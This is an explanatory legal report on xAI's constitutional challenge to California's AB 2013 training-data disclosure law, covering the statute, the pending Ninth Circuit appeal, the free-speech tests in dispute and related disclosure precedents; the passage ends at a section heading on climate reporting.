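# xAI's Ninth Circuit appeal and what it means for state AI transparency laws

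## The California law, the lawsuit and the stage it has reached

*X.AI LLC v. Bonta* is a federal lawsuit over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. The plaintiff, xAI, makes the Grok models and now belongs to SpaceX. It argues that the law violates the US Constitution and wants the courts to stop California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, from enforcing it. In March 2026 a federal trial judge refused to block enforcement while the lawsuit runs, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states.

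The appeal judges heard argument on 18 November 2026. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), and no report of one had appeared by 5 December. AB 2013 remains in force for xAI and all other developers.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that backs the law, describes the case as one of the first major federal tests of whether a state can make AI companies disclose basic facts about training data (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) notes that the statute is fairly modest. He thinks the case is worth following mainly because companies could raise the same constitutional arguments against other state and federal transparency rules.

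### Whom the law covers, and when

The governor signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) on 28 September 2024. The three-page bill adds two sections to California's Civil Code. Section 3110 defines the terms, and section 3111 imposes the duty. A housekeeping bill, AB 1170, restated section 3111 in 2025, so some databases list the duty under AB 1170. The wording in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws, differs from the original only by a small grammatical correction.

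Section 3110 defines a developer as any person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system or service for use by members of the public. A firm that retrains someone else's model and releases the result is covered because it "substantially modifies" the model. A company that builds a tool only for its own affiliates or only for a hospital's medical staff is not covered, because the definition does not count either group as the public. The definition applies regardless of size or price, and Popular AI finds no general exemption for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

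The first deadline was 1 January 2026. Since then, a developer has had to post its documentation each time before it makes a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, publicly available to Californians. A substantial modification is a new version, release or other update that materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. The definition expressly includes the results of retraining and of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of data.

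The law also covers systems released as far back as 1 January 2022, almost three years before the governor signed the bill. That includes every model xAI has released. According to *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company began building models in the spring of 2023 and released the first, Grok-1, that November.

The law reaches back to 2022, but that date narrowed the original bill. CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024) shows that earlier drafts had no starting date and applied to AI of every kind. Those drafts also asked less of developers whose systems were available before 2025. Such developers could have relied on the information reasonably available to them, and those who found nothing could have described how they had searched. Legislators dropped that allowance, and the final text gives no express relief to a developer with poor records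 of an early model.

### What a developer has to publish

The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets used in developing the system. Section 3111 lists twelve topics for it:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points;
4. the types of data points, meaning the kinds of label used or, for unlabelled data, its general characteristics;
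5. whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or lie entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, that is, data about groups of consumers rather than individuals;
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose;
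10. the period over which the data were collected, with a notice if collection continues;
11. the dates on which the datasets first went into use during development;
12. whether development involved synthetic data generation, in which a developer uses seed data to create artificial data with similar statistical properties.

About half of these topics are, on their face, yes-or-no questions. For the third, the statute allows general ranges, and estimates if a dataset keeps changing. The drafts in CalMatters' record also required the format of the data points, sample values, and a description of any data cleaning. The final text requires developers to say only whether cleaning took place and why.

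Other parts of the wording have the opposite effect. The list is open-ended ("including, but not limited to"), and the statute doesn't define "dataset", "data point" or "high-level". xAI complains in its motion that it cannot tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages long.

Much of the lawsuit depends on how specific the disclosures must be, which remains unclear. If a sentence about publicly available web data satisfies the first topic, xAI reveals very little by complying, but if California can require a list of named sources, the company's concern about its trade secrets is much more serious. Sokhansanj noted in January 2026 that the attorney general had issued no guidance on the point and had not begun enforcement, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted fairly general summaries.

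The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is either to help ensure security and integrity or to operate aircraft in the national airspace. It also exempts systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes if only a federal entity can use them. It does not exempt trade secrets, and it gives developers no procedure for marking information as confidential, an omission xAI relies on heavily.

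AB 2013 also has no penalty clause. It creates a duty to publish, but the consequences of a breach depend on other law, most likely California's Unfair Competition Law.

### xAI's three constitutional claims

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It also posted a short disclosure dated 30 December, as a precaution, which by its account reveals no trade secrets. So the company is not refusing to publish anything at all. Its stated fear is that California will find the disclosure too thin and demand more.

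xAI's first claim, the takings claim, rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. In California law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. xAI says this covers the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them, which correspond closely to topics 1, 3 and 9. It argues that publication would destroy the secret and that California offers no payment. According to Popular AI's summary, the state responds that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

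The second claim is about compelled speech, meaning speech that the government requires a person or company to make. The First Amendment protects a decision to stay silent as well as a decision to speak, and xAI argues that this holds for plain statements of fact too. Everything then depends on how strictly a court examines the law, and there are three candidate tests:

- Under the *Zauderer* test, which takes its name from a Supreme Court case of 1985, a state may require disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.
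- Under intermediate scrutiny, also called the *Central Hudson* test, the law must directly advance a substantial state interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- Under strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a state to pass, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest.

Courts apply intermediate scrutiny or a less demanding test to commercial speech, which is speech tied to the sale of goods or services. The First Amendment protects it less than other speech. xAI asks for strict scrutiny and says the law would also fail intermediate scrutiny. California regards the summaries as factual information about a product and wants the less demanding test. The trial judge applied intermediate scrutiny, based on the early record before him.

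xAI's third claim is that AB 2013 is too vague. The Fourteenth Amendment's due process guarantee requires a law to give people fair notice of what they must do, and xAI argues that the undefined terms and the open-ended list prevent AB 2013 from doing so. It adds that the statute refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to datasets used in its "development", which xAI considers a much larger body of material.

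xAI does not press all three claims in the same form. It attacks the law as vague on its face, that is, for everyone, and also as applied to xAI. The takings and speech claims concern only the law's application to xAI. Success on those two would most naturally protect xAI alone, yet the motion asks the court to bar the attorney general from enforcing AB 2013 without confining the order to one company, and its caption describes the case as an "action seeking statewide relief". How many developers an eventual order would shelter is thus a separate matter from whether xAI wins one.

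### What a preliminary injunction requires

Lawsuits of this kind can take years, and xAI did not want to live under the law in the meantime. In January 2026 it therefore asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement of a law while the lawsuit proceeds. Its motion sets out four things that it had to show:

1. a substantial likelihood of success on the merits, meaning on the constitutional claims themselves;
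2. a substantial threat of irreparable injury, a harm that a later victory could not undo;
3. that this injury outweighs the harm an injunction would do to the state;
4. that an injunction would serve the public interest.

The first factor matters most here because xAI rests much of its case for relief on it. The company argues that losing a constitutional right, however briefly, is an irreparable injury, so if it is probably right about the Constitution, it has probably shown the injury too. It also claims two harms that don't depend on the constitutional argument. Disclosing a secret to competitors could not be undone, and xAI says it could not recover the cost of cataloguing its datasets. Both harms, though, depend on California demanding more than the summary xAI has already posted.

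Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court for the Central District of California, denied the motion in March. He accepted that xAI had standing, the right to bring the case, but found that it had not shown it was likely to succeed on any of its three claims. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he objected, among other things, that the company had relied on generalisations and hypotheticals about the industry.

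### From the trial court to the Ninth Circuit

The dates in PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* show that the trial-court filings followed one another quickly. The appeal has moved more slowly.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 September 2024 | The governor signs AB 2013 |
| 29 December 2025 | xAI sues |
| 1 January 2026 | AB 2013 takes effect |
| 16 January | xAI moves for a preliminary injunction |
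| 2 and 9 February | California opposes the motion; xAI replies |
| 23 February | Judge Bernal hears argument and asks the state for a further filing |
| 27 February and 2 March | California files it; xAI responds |
| 4 March | Judge Bernal denies the injunction |
| 17 March | xAI appeals (No. 26-1591) |
| Mid-May | xAI files its opening brief |
| 15 July | California files its brief |
| 22 July | Outside groups file amicus briefs in support of the law |
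| 4 September | xAI files its reply brief |
| 18 November | The Ninth Circuit hears argument |

After the March order, Judge Bernal also paused proceedings on the underlying claims in his own court until the appeal is over. Accounts of the case sometimes give dates a day apart. Bloomberg Law put the denial on Thursday 5 March, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported it late on 4 March. CAIDP dates the opening brief to 15 May, but the copy Popular AI links to is dated 14 May.

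An amicus brief is a filing from a non-party that wants to inform the court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the required summary to an ingredient label and urged the judges to apply the *Zauderer* test. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which litigates for free speech, also supported California. In its brief, it argues that courts should review such laws under a relaxed standard when they help accurate information about commercial products circulate, according to Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

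### Why the appeal will not settle whether the law is valid

xAI has appealed Judge Bernal's March order, which denied it temporary relief from AB 2013. The Ninth Circuit has to decide whether California may keep enforcing the law while the lawsuit continues. The lawsuit will go on after that ruling unless one side gives up. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, by the law firm Jones Walker, notes that Judge Bernal did not declare the law constitutional and held only that xAI had not met a demanding standard for emergency relief. If the appeal judges agree with him, xAI can still return to his court, produce the specific evidence he found missing, and win. California can also still win the case if they reverse him and order an injunction.

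However, the judges can hardly assess xAI's chances on the speech claim without some view of which free-speech test applies. Lawfare expects their answer to influence how courts judge other AI transparency laws, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told the court that its reasoning, as well as the result, would shape the constitutional basis for AI governance.

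## Choosing the free-speech test for a required disclosure

A required disclosure is much more likely to survive a free-speech challenge under some tests than under others. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, but most disclosure laws survive if *Zauderer* applies.

To choose a test, a court asks whether the law compels speech, whether that speech is commercial, whether it is purely factual and uncontroversial, whether the burden is undue, and whether the law discriminates by content or viewpoint. One answer can settle the matter. If the speech is not commercial, for example, the lenient tests do not apply and California probably loses.

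The trial judge used intermediate scrutiny, which is neither side's first choice. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that xAI wants a stricter test, while California and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology want "rational basis" review. Courts apply this kind of review under *Zauderer*.

No known amicus brief supports xAI, but the company set out its theory at length in an amicus brief it filed in March 2026 to support a drug-industry petition to the Supreme Court. That brief, *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), attacks a Ninth Circuit ruling on an Oregon drug-pricing law and discusses AB 2013 by name.

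### Does the law compel speech?

AB 2013 compels speech because it makes developers publish statements that some of them would rather not make. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and the coalition that joined its brief accept this.

The Supreme Court recognised a right to stay silent in *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), holding that New Hampshire could not punish a couple for covering up the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on their number plates. AB 2013 requires facts rather than a motto, but the right also covers statements of fact that a speaker would prefer to avoid. The Court said so in *Hurley* (1995), when it let the private organisers of a Boston parade turn away a gay, lesbian and bisexual group that wanted to march under its own banner.

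*Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) is closer to xAI's situation. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of the money they collected had gone to charity. The Court struck the rule down under a demanding test, even though the fundraisers only had to state a number. It reasoned that requiring people to say something they would otherwise omit changes the content of their speech. Laws that regulate speech by its content normally face strict scrutiny, so the analysis of AB 2013 starts there.

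xAI gives a business reason for protecting silence as strongly as speech. Its choice of training data helps Grok stand out, it says, and talking about that choice would give the advantage away to rivals.

However, *Riley* helps xAI less than it may seem to. Fundraisers who ask for donations also argue for a cause, which is fully protected speech. The Court held that any commercial element was too intertwined with that advocacy to treat separately. xAI's training-data summary accompanies a product and involves no such advocacy.

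### Is the speech commercial?

The First Amendment protects commercial speech largely because consumers benefit from the information. The Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), when it struck down a ban on advertising the prices of prescription drugs. The same reasoning makes disclosure rules easier to justify, because a seller has a weaker claim to keep facts from buyers if the purpose of protection is to inform them.

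xAI argues that the category covers only speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. It takes that definition from *United States v. United Foods* (2001), in which a mushroom producer successfully objected to paying for an industry advertising campaign. A web page about training data doesn't offer anything for sale, and xAI would have to publish it even if it never advertised Grok. In its Ninth Circuit brief, xAI also argues that it has no economic motive to make the disclosure.

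California answers that consumers will use the information to choose between AI models. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's brief as calling this "classic commercial speech". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology extends its ingredient-label comparison to alcohol percentages and country-of-origin labels. It also points out that xAI left out the word "usually" when quoting the definition of commercial speech in *United Foods*.

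*Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) is a bigger problem for xAI than the missing word. A condom manufacturer wanted to mail the public pamphlets about contraception and sexually transmitted disease. The Supreme Court classed the pamphlets as commercial speech even though it found that they did more than propose a sale. It pointed to three features in combination: the pamphlets were advertisements, they referred to a product, and the company had an economic motive for sending them. Commercial speech must therefore be a wider category than xAI's definition allows. But *Bolger* doesn't decide the issue for California either, because a compelled summary refers to a product without being an advertisement, and the company publishes it only to comply with the law.

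The coalition replies that the Court developed these features for speech that companies choose to make, so they fit compelled disclosures badly. The Ninth Circuit took the same view in the Oregon case. The coalition also says that if a company's reluctance made a disclosure non-commercial, as xAI's point about motive implies, many familiar labels would face strict scrutiny. Drug companies have no commercial motive to publicise dangerous interactions, and food producers would rather not list saturated fat.

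xAI is on firmer ground when it asks where California's theory stops. Almost any fact about a company might influence some customer. xAI suggests that states could make Hermès explain who gets to buy a Birkin bag, or make Goldman Sachs publish the working hours of its junior bankers. They could even make a carmaker admit that it thinks a rival's SUV is better. It calls the Ninth Circuit's test circular: any information that helps a customer decide counts as information about a transaction, so the test excludes nothing, and companies with products to sell end up with weaker rights than other speakers. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, raised a similar worry in a 2014 case about country-of-origin labels on meat, although he voted to uphold the labels.

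A court could answer this objection by limiting the category to facts about the product itself. That rule would cover fat content and training data, but not a carmaker's private opinion of its rivals or a bank's working hours. According to the coalition, xAI's own lawyers likened training data to ingredients at the February hearing, while arguing that the data were trade secrets. xAI's Supreme Court brief mentions Coca-Cola's secret formula, but food law requires Coca-Cola to list its ingredients and lets it keep the recipe secret. How closely AB 2013 resembles an ingredient list depends on how much detail California demands.

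AB 2013 covers free systems and government agencies, even though they may involve no commercial transaction. This is a weakness in California's theory that the required summary is commercial speech, and a volunteer who releases a free model could argue that it isn't. xAI is badly placed to make that argument because it sells access to Grok and its free-speech claim concerns only the law's application to itself.

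### Does *Zauderer* apply outside misleading advertising?

If the court finds that the speech is commercial, it has to choose between the two more lenient tests. The parties disagree about how broadly *Zauderer* applies.

The case concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the state's requirement that he say so. It called an advertiser's interest in withholding such facts minimal, and allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms on which a service is available.

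xAI reads the decision as a rule about deception. A state may ban misleading advertisements outright, so it may take the milder step of making the advertiser correct them. xAI says that this logic doesn't extend to a company that has said nothing misleading, or nothing at all. It adds that the Supreme Court has never applied *Zauderer* in any other setting. In *Milavetz* (2010), for example, the Court used it to uphold a rule that firms advertising debt relief must say that they help people file for bankruptcy. Those firms had also chosen to advertise. In *United Foods*, where there was no deception to correct, the Court declined to apply *Zauderer*.

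This argument fairly describes what the Supreme Court has upheld, but it is less convincing as an account of what the Court has said. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about pregnancy centres, the majority wrote that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings. xAI acknowledges this in a footnote, but the same sentence of the opinion also covers purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. California describes its training-data summaries in much the same terms.

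The coalition also cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which involved Florida and Texas laws that required social media platforms to explain to users why they had removed posts. The Court told the lower courts to ask whether those disclosures unduly burdened expression, and it cited *Zauderer* even though the laws were not aimed at deceptive advertising. *Moody* is weaker support than the passage in *NIFLA* because the Court sent both cases back without deciding whether the disclosure rules were valid.

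Sokhansanj and Arnold describe xAI's reading as a minority position. The Ninth Circuit has already rejected it, so the argument may fare better at the Supreme Court. Sokhansanj and Arnold also find that the other courts disagree with one another. Some treat *Zauderer* as the general rule for compelled commercial speech, while others treat it as an exception to intermediate scrutiny.

The Knight First Amendment Institute proposes a relaxed standard that would give governments "substantial leeway". That leeway would depend on the product information's value to the public, not on whether a company had misled anyone.

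### Is the information purely factual and uncontroversial?

*NIFLA* shows that a true statement can fail this part of the test. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

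xAI's injunction motion overstates *NIFLA* by citing it as a case in which a compelled notice triggered strict scrutiny. The Court said that such content-based rules normally face strict scrutiny, but it struck down the notice because the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny. The facts are also quite different from those under AB 2013, where developers write their own summaries about their own products.

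Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that the summaries are factual almost by definition, since anything a developer reports accurately will be true. A true statement can still mislead, but a developer worried about that can add an explanation. The coalition says xAI has dropped its earlier argument that the disclosures are non-factual and controversial.

xAI does object to two of the twelve topics: how the datasets further the system's "intended purpose", and the intended purpose of any data cleaning. These call for something closer to an explanation than a number or a yes. A developer might clean its data to remove duplicates, but it might also do so to remove text that it considers hateful, and describing the second purpose could involve a contested judgement. The coalition replies that nobody disputes why developers clean data. That is true of duplicates and less obviously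 true of hateful text, although AB 2013 does not require developers to classify their data in those terms.

Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be drawing an informal line. In their reading, judges are more suspicious of disclosures that make a company condemn its own product or adopt the state's view of a disputed subject than of disclosures that tell users how a product works. Most of AB 2013's topics are of the second kind. The copyright topic could cause more trouble, because developers and authors disagree about whether training on copyrighted work is lawful. But under the statute, developers must disclose only whether their datasets include such work, and they can say yes without conceding that they broke the law.

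### Is the burden undue?

Even a factual disclosure fails *Zauderer* if it is unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Supreme Court applied this limit to the second notice requirement in *NIFLA*, a California rule that made unlicensed pregnancy centres state in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages, that they had no licence. The Court noted that a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have to surround those words with a 29-word government statement. It struck the rule down without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied, because the rule failed even that test.

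xAI's original complaint called AB 2013 "onerous and economically devastating". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology responds that xAI has not said what the burden is. It notes that AI developers already publish "model cards", which describe a model and its performance, and that xAI has already posted a disclosure under the law. It adds that xAI was recently valued at $250 billion. The Knight Institute also sees no apparent undue burden on xAI's speech.

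Under *Zauderer*, the usual concern is that a disclosure will burden speech by crowding out or discouraging other things the speaker wants to say. A summary on a separate web page doesn't interrupt anything xAI says about Grok. The harms xAI stresses most, the cost of cataloguing old datasets and the loss of trade secrets, aren't burdens of that kind. They may matter a great deal to the takings claim but little under *Zauderer*.

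xAI does make one argument that fits the question, warning in its motion that developers may drop datasets they fear California will consider biased. If choosing training data is protected expression, that would chill speech. But xAI would first have to establish that it is, and then show that requiring a general summary is likely to change which data developers choose.

### What if *Zauderer* does not apply?

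If the speech is commercial but the disclosure falls outside *Zauderer*, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny, using the test from *Central Hudson* (1980). In that case, New York had banned an electric utility from advertising to promote the use of electricity. The Supreme Court agreed that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban directly advanced it, but struck down the ban because it was more extensive than necessary. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), the Court relaxed that last requirement, holding that a state needs only a reasonable fit between its aim and its rule, even if a less restrictive rule is possible.

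In its Supreme Court brief, xAI says that the Ninth Circuit made a category error when it applied the *Central Hudson* test to Oregon's drug-pricing law. *Central Hudson* was about a restriction on speech, and xAI argues that the Supreme Court has never extended that relaxed test to compelled speech. The same objection would apply to AB 2013. The coalition agrees that *Central Hudson* is mainly for restrictions, but concludes that courts should use *Zauderer* for disclosures, with *Central Hudson* as the fallback. *NIFLA* gives xAI's position limited support. The Court did apply intermediate scrutiny to a compelled notice in that case, but only to show that the notice would fail even that test.

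xAI also argues that AB 2013 would fail intermediate scrutiny. Consumers care about how a model performs, it says in its motion, and they lack the expertise to judge a model by the size or source of its datasets. Model cards and outside tests would serve them better.

 

xAI also finds it odd that a consumer law covers every model released since 2022, including those that few people still use. It draws on *Riley* here as well, since the Court thought donors' interest in learning where their money went was less weighty than the state claimed.

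California's supporters dispute that testing a model is enough. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports on a brief in which CAIDP, the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and a group of AI researchers argue that a model's outputs alone don't reliably show whether its training data contained personal information, illegal material or the answers to benchmark tests. A model trained on the answers will score well without being as capable as it looks, so the performance figures xAI prefers may depend on what was in the training data.

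Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology adds examples of buyers who might use the information. Financial advisers may need to know whether a model has absorbed inside information, and hospitals have to consider medical privacy law. Such buyers can employ people who understand datasets, which answers xAI's point about expertise. But the examples don't show that these buyers would get what they need from a *high-level* summary. For example, an adviser who reads that the data came from the public web learns little about whether it included inside information.

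Each side makes two claims about the summaries that are in tension. California says the summaries are too general to expose secrets but informative enough to guide a purchase. xAI says they would let rivals copy its models but mean nothing to customers. Either position could be true, since rivals and customers need different information, but each side needs evidence about what a compliant summary would contain.

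### Does the law discriminate by content or viewpoint?

Any law that requires a particular disclosure regulates speech by its content, so xAI gains little by proving that AB 2013 does so. A lenient test may still apply if the speech is commercial. But a finding of viewpoint discrimination, in which the government favours one opinion over another, could lead to far stricter review even if California had won on every earlier question.

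xAI bases its first argument on the exemptions. AB 2013 spares systems for security, aircraft operation and national defence, but not, for example, systems for creative writing. xAI calls these distinctions proxies for viewpoint and cites *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). That case concerned a Texas city's stricter rules for signs advertising things located elsewhere. The Court warned that a state cannot disguise a content-based rule by writing it in terms of purpose, but it ruled that the city's distinction was neutral on its face.

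xAI's argument about the exemptions is one of its weaker ones. The exemptions depend on what a system does and who can use it, not on the developer's opinions. The defence exemption covers systems available only to federal entities, which ordinary consumers could not choose anyway. The exemptions might help xAI with a separate objection, that the law is a poor fit for its purpose.

xAI's second argument is that California wants to influence what models say by putting pressure on the data behind them. It infers this from a Senate analysis of the bill, which said that transparency would help to "identify and mitigate biases". xAI relies on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors. The Court looked at the legislature's stated purpose and found that the law targeted particular speakers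 and messages. xAI also cites *Moody*, where the Court said that states may not interfere with private speech to advance their own idea of ideological balance.

The coalition replies that bias in data is usually a technical fault. A traffic model trained only on weekday journeys will predict weekends badly, and a medical imaging model trained on older patients may miss disease in younger ones. xAI's argument did not persuade the trial judge either. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he noted that xAI's most striking quotation, about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", came from a trade union federation that supported the bill.

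That still leaves the milder phrase about mitigating biases. The coalition quotes the same passage of the Senate analysis as xAI, but as evidence of California's legitimate interests. The statute's text favours California, because none of the twelve topics mentions bias and no developer has to change its data or its model's answers. xAI would have a stronger case if officials started using the summaries to target models whose political slant they disliked.

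### One disclosure under the three tests

AB 2013 requires a developer to state whether its datasets include personal information. This requirement, the seventh topic in the law, shows how much depends on the choice of test.

| Test | What the court would ask | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Is the answer factual and uncontroversial, and is the burden on speech small? | The requirement stands |
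| Intermediate scrutiny | Does the answer directly advance a substantial interest, with a reasonable fit? | It probably stands, if California can show that the answer is useful |
| Strict scrutiny | Is the interest compelling, and is the requirement narrowly tailored to it? | It probably falls |

Under *Zauderer*, California has an easy argument. The developer gives a factual answer about its own product, takes no side in a public dispute and can add whatever explanation it likes. The rule also has a plausible reason behind it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology points out that models sometimes reproduce their training data word for word, including private email addresses and phone numbers. Having to check old datasets does little to stop xAI from speaking, though xAI could complain about the work.

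A yes-or-no answer helps California under intermediate scrutiny because it would be hard to design a less extensive disclosure. But if nearly every large developer answers yes, such a brief answer won't help anyone choose between models, and xAI can say that it does little for privacy. California would want evidence that users act on the answer, for instance by keeping sensitive work away from certain models. The researchers' point that outputs don't reliably reveal personal information would help the state explain why testing can't replace disclosure.

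Under strict scrutiny, the requirement might fail even if privacy is a compelling interest. xAI could argue that California should instead enforce its privacy laws directly, or collect the information confidentially and investigate developers that cause concern. In *Riley*, the Court suggested that the state could publish fundraisers' financial reports itself instead of making fundraisers recite the figures to donors. California could similarly gather information from developers and publish its own guide, although requiring them to report to the state would also raise a compelled-speech question.

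## Applying the Ninth Circuit's earlier disclosure rulings

The three judges who heard xAI's appeal can't choose freely among the two sides' readings of Supreme Court cases. The Ninth Circuit normally decides appeals in panels of three, and its published opinions bind the trial courts below it and later panels, even those that think an earlier panel got the law wrong. Only the Supreme Court or a larger group of the circuit's own judges, usually eleven, sitting "en banc" can overrule such an opinion. In *Miller v. Gammie* (2003), the circuit recognised one exception, which lets a panel depart from an earlier opinion if a later decision of a higher court is clearly irreconcilable with it.

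This rule hurts xAI. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), for instance, the Ninth Circuit let a city require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on exposure to radio waves. It applied *Zauderer* without requiring any deception by the shops. The panel therefore can't simply adopt xAI's argument that *Zauderer* covers only misleading advertising. xAI still has to make the argument now to preserve it for an en banc court or the Supreme Court.

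Since 2024, the Ninth Circuit has issued three opinions on laws that, like AB 2013, require companies to report on how they do business. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked California's requirement to report on contested online content. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), it upheld Oregon's requirement to report on drug prices. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (9 November 2026), it let some of California's climate reporting requirements go ahead and found others likely unconstitutional.

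*X Corp.* and *Sanchez*, like xAI's case, were appeals over preliminary injunctions, so the court decided only who was likely to win. Its conclusions about what counts as commercial speech and which test applies are still binding, but those about the evidence matter less here because California has to defend AB 2013 on a different record.

### *X Corp. v. Bonta*: reports on contested content

AB 587, a 2022 California law, required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year. Each company had to say whether its terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference, and to supply any definitions it had. It also had to describe how it enforced its rules on these categories and report how many posts it had flagged or acted against. X Corp., the social media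 company that combined with xAI in 2025, challenged the law in court.

The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling for the reports about these categories. It held that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny, and found that the requirement to file them would probably fail.

The court reached this conclusion because the reports revealed opinions. A company's terms of service tell users what they are getting, and the court was willing to assume that a state could treat disclosures about them as commercial speech. But AB 587 also required a company to convey its view of whether and how to define and moderate controversial speech. California defended this as mere transparency, and the court responded, "transparency into what?" The reports would show, for example, whether a company regarded posts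 about election fraud as misinformation.

The court also thought California could have asked for less. The state might have required a company to disclose whether it moderated a category without publicly defining it, or to release a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. California settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the provisions.

*X Corp.* is xAI's best precedent in the circuit. Under it, California can't win merely by calling AB 2013 a transparency law. The state describes its aim in similar terms. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* quotes the state's brief as saying that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency to the public. After *X Corp.*, the judges have to ask what the summaries reveal.

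An important difference, however, is that AB 587 named the controversial categories and made companies take a position on each. AB 2013 doesn't require xAI to say whether its data contain misinformation or extremism, or how it defines those terms.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, another 2024 ruling, the Ninth Circuit kept blocking a requirement in a California children's privacy law. The provision required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children and how they would reduce the risk. The court blocked it because it made companies give opinions about potential harm, including harm from other people's speech. Like *X Corp.*, the case involved a duty to evaluate content, which is harder for a state to defend than a duty to describe a product.

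### *PhRMA v. Stolfi*: reports on drug prices

A 2018 Oregon law requires drug manufacturers to report to a state agency when they raise a drug's price by 10% or more in a year, if a month's supply costs at least $100. Much of the report consists of figures, such as the drug's sales revenue, profit, manufacturing and marketing costs, and prices in other countries. But the manufacturer must also state the factors that contributed to the increase. A separate provision covers expensive new drugs.

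PhRMA, the industry's trade association, won in the trial court, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in August 2025. *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, written by Judge Koh, treated the reports as commercial speech, held that requiring them survived intermediate scrutiny, and rejected PhRMA's takings claim.

*Stolfi* undercuts several of xAI's points about AB 2013. The court classed the Oregon reports as commercial because they concern the sale of a product, even though they aren't advertisements, don't offer anything for sale, and are reports that manufacturers would rather not write. If the panel follows *Stolfi*, xAI can't avoid that classification merely by showing that its summary sits on a separate web page or that it publishes the summary only because the law requires it.

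xAI can try to distinguish the case by pointing out that price is a term of every sale, whereas the contents of a training dataset are not. That is a real difference, but it doesn't cover everything in the Oregon reports. A patient who buys a drug doesn't bargain over the manufacturer's marketing costs or its foreign prices. Those facts help the public to judge the price, much as facts about training data might help a customer to judge a model.

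A disclosure requirement can be struck down even if the disclosure counts as commercial speech. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit blocked a cancer warning that California required for glyphosate, a weedkiller. The warning concerned a product on sale, but it failed intermediate scrutiny. Most regulators had not found that glyphosate causes cancer, so the court thought the state was making sellers endorse one side of a scientific dispute. AB 2013 is less likely to have this problem because developers write their own descriptions.

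*Stolfi* may be overturned. PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, and xAI filed its March 2026 brief to support that request. But *Stolfi* binds the panel until the Supreme Court or an en banc court changes the law.

### *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*: reports on climate

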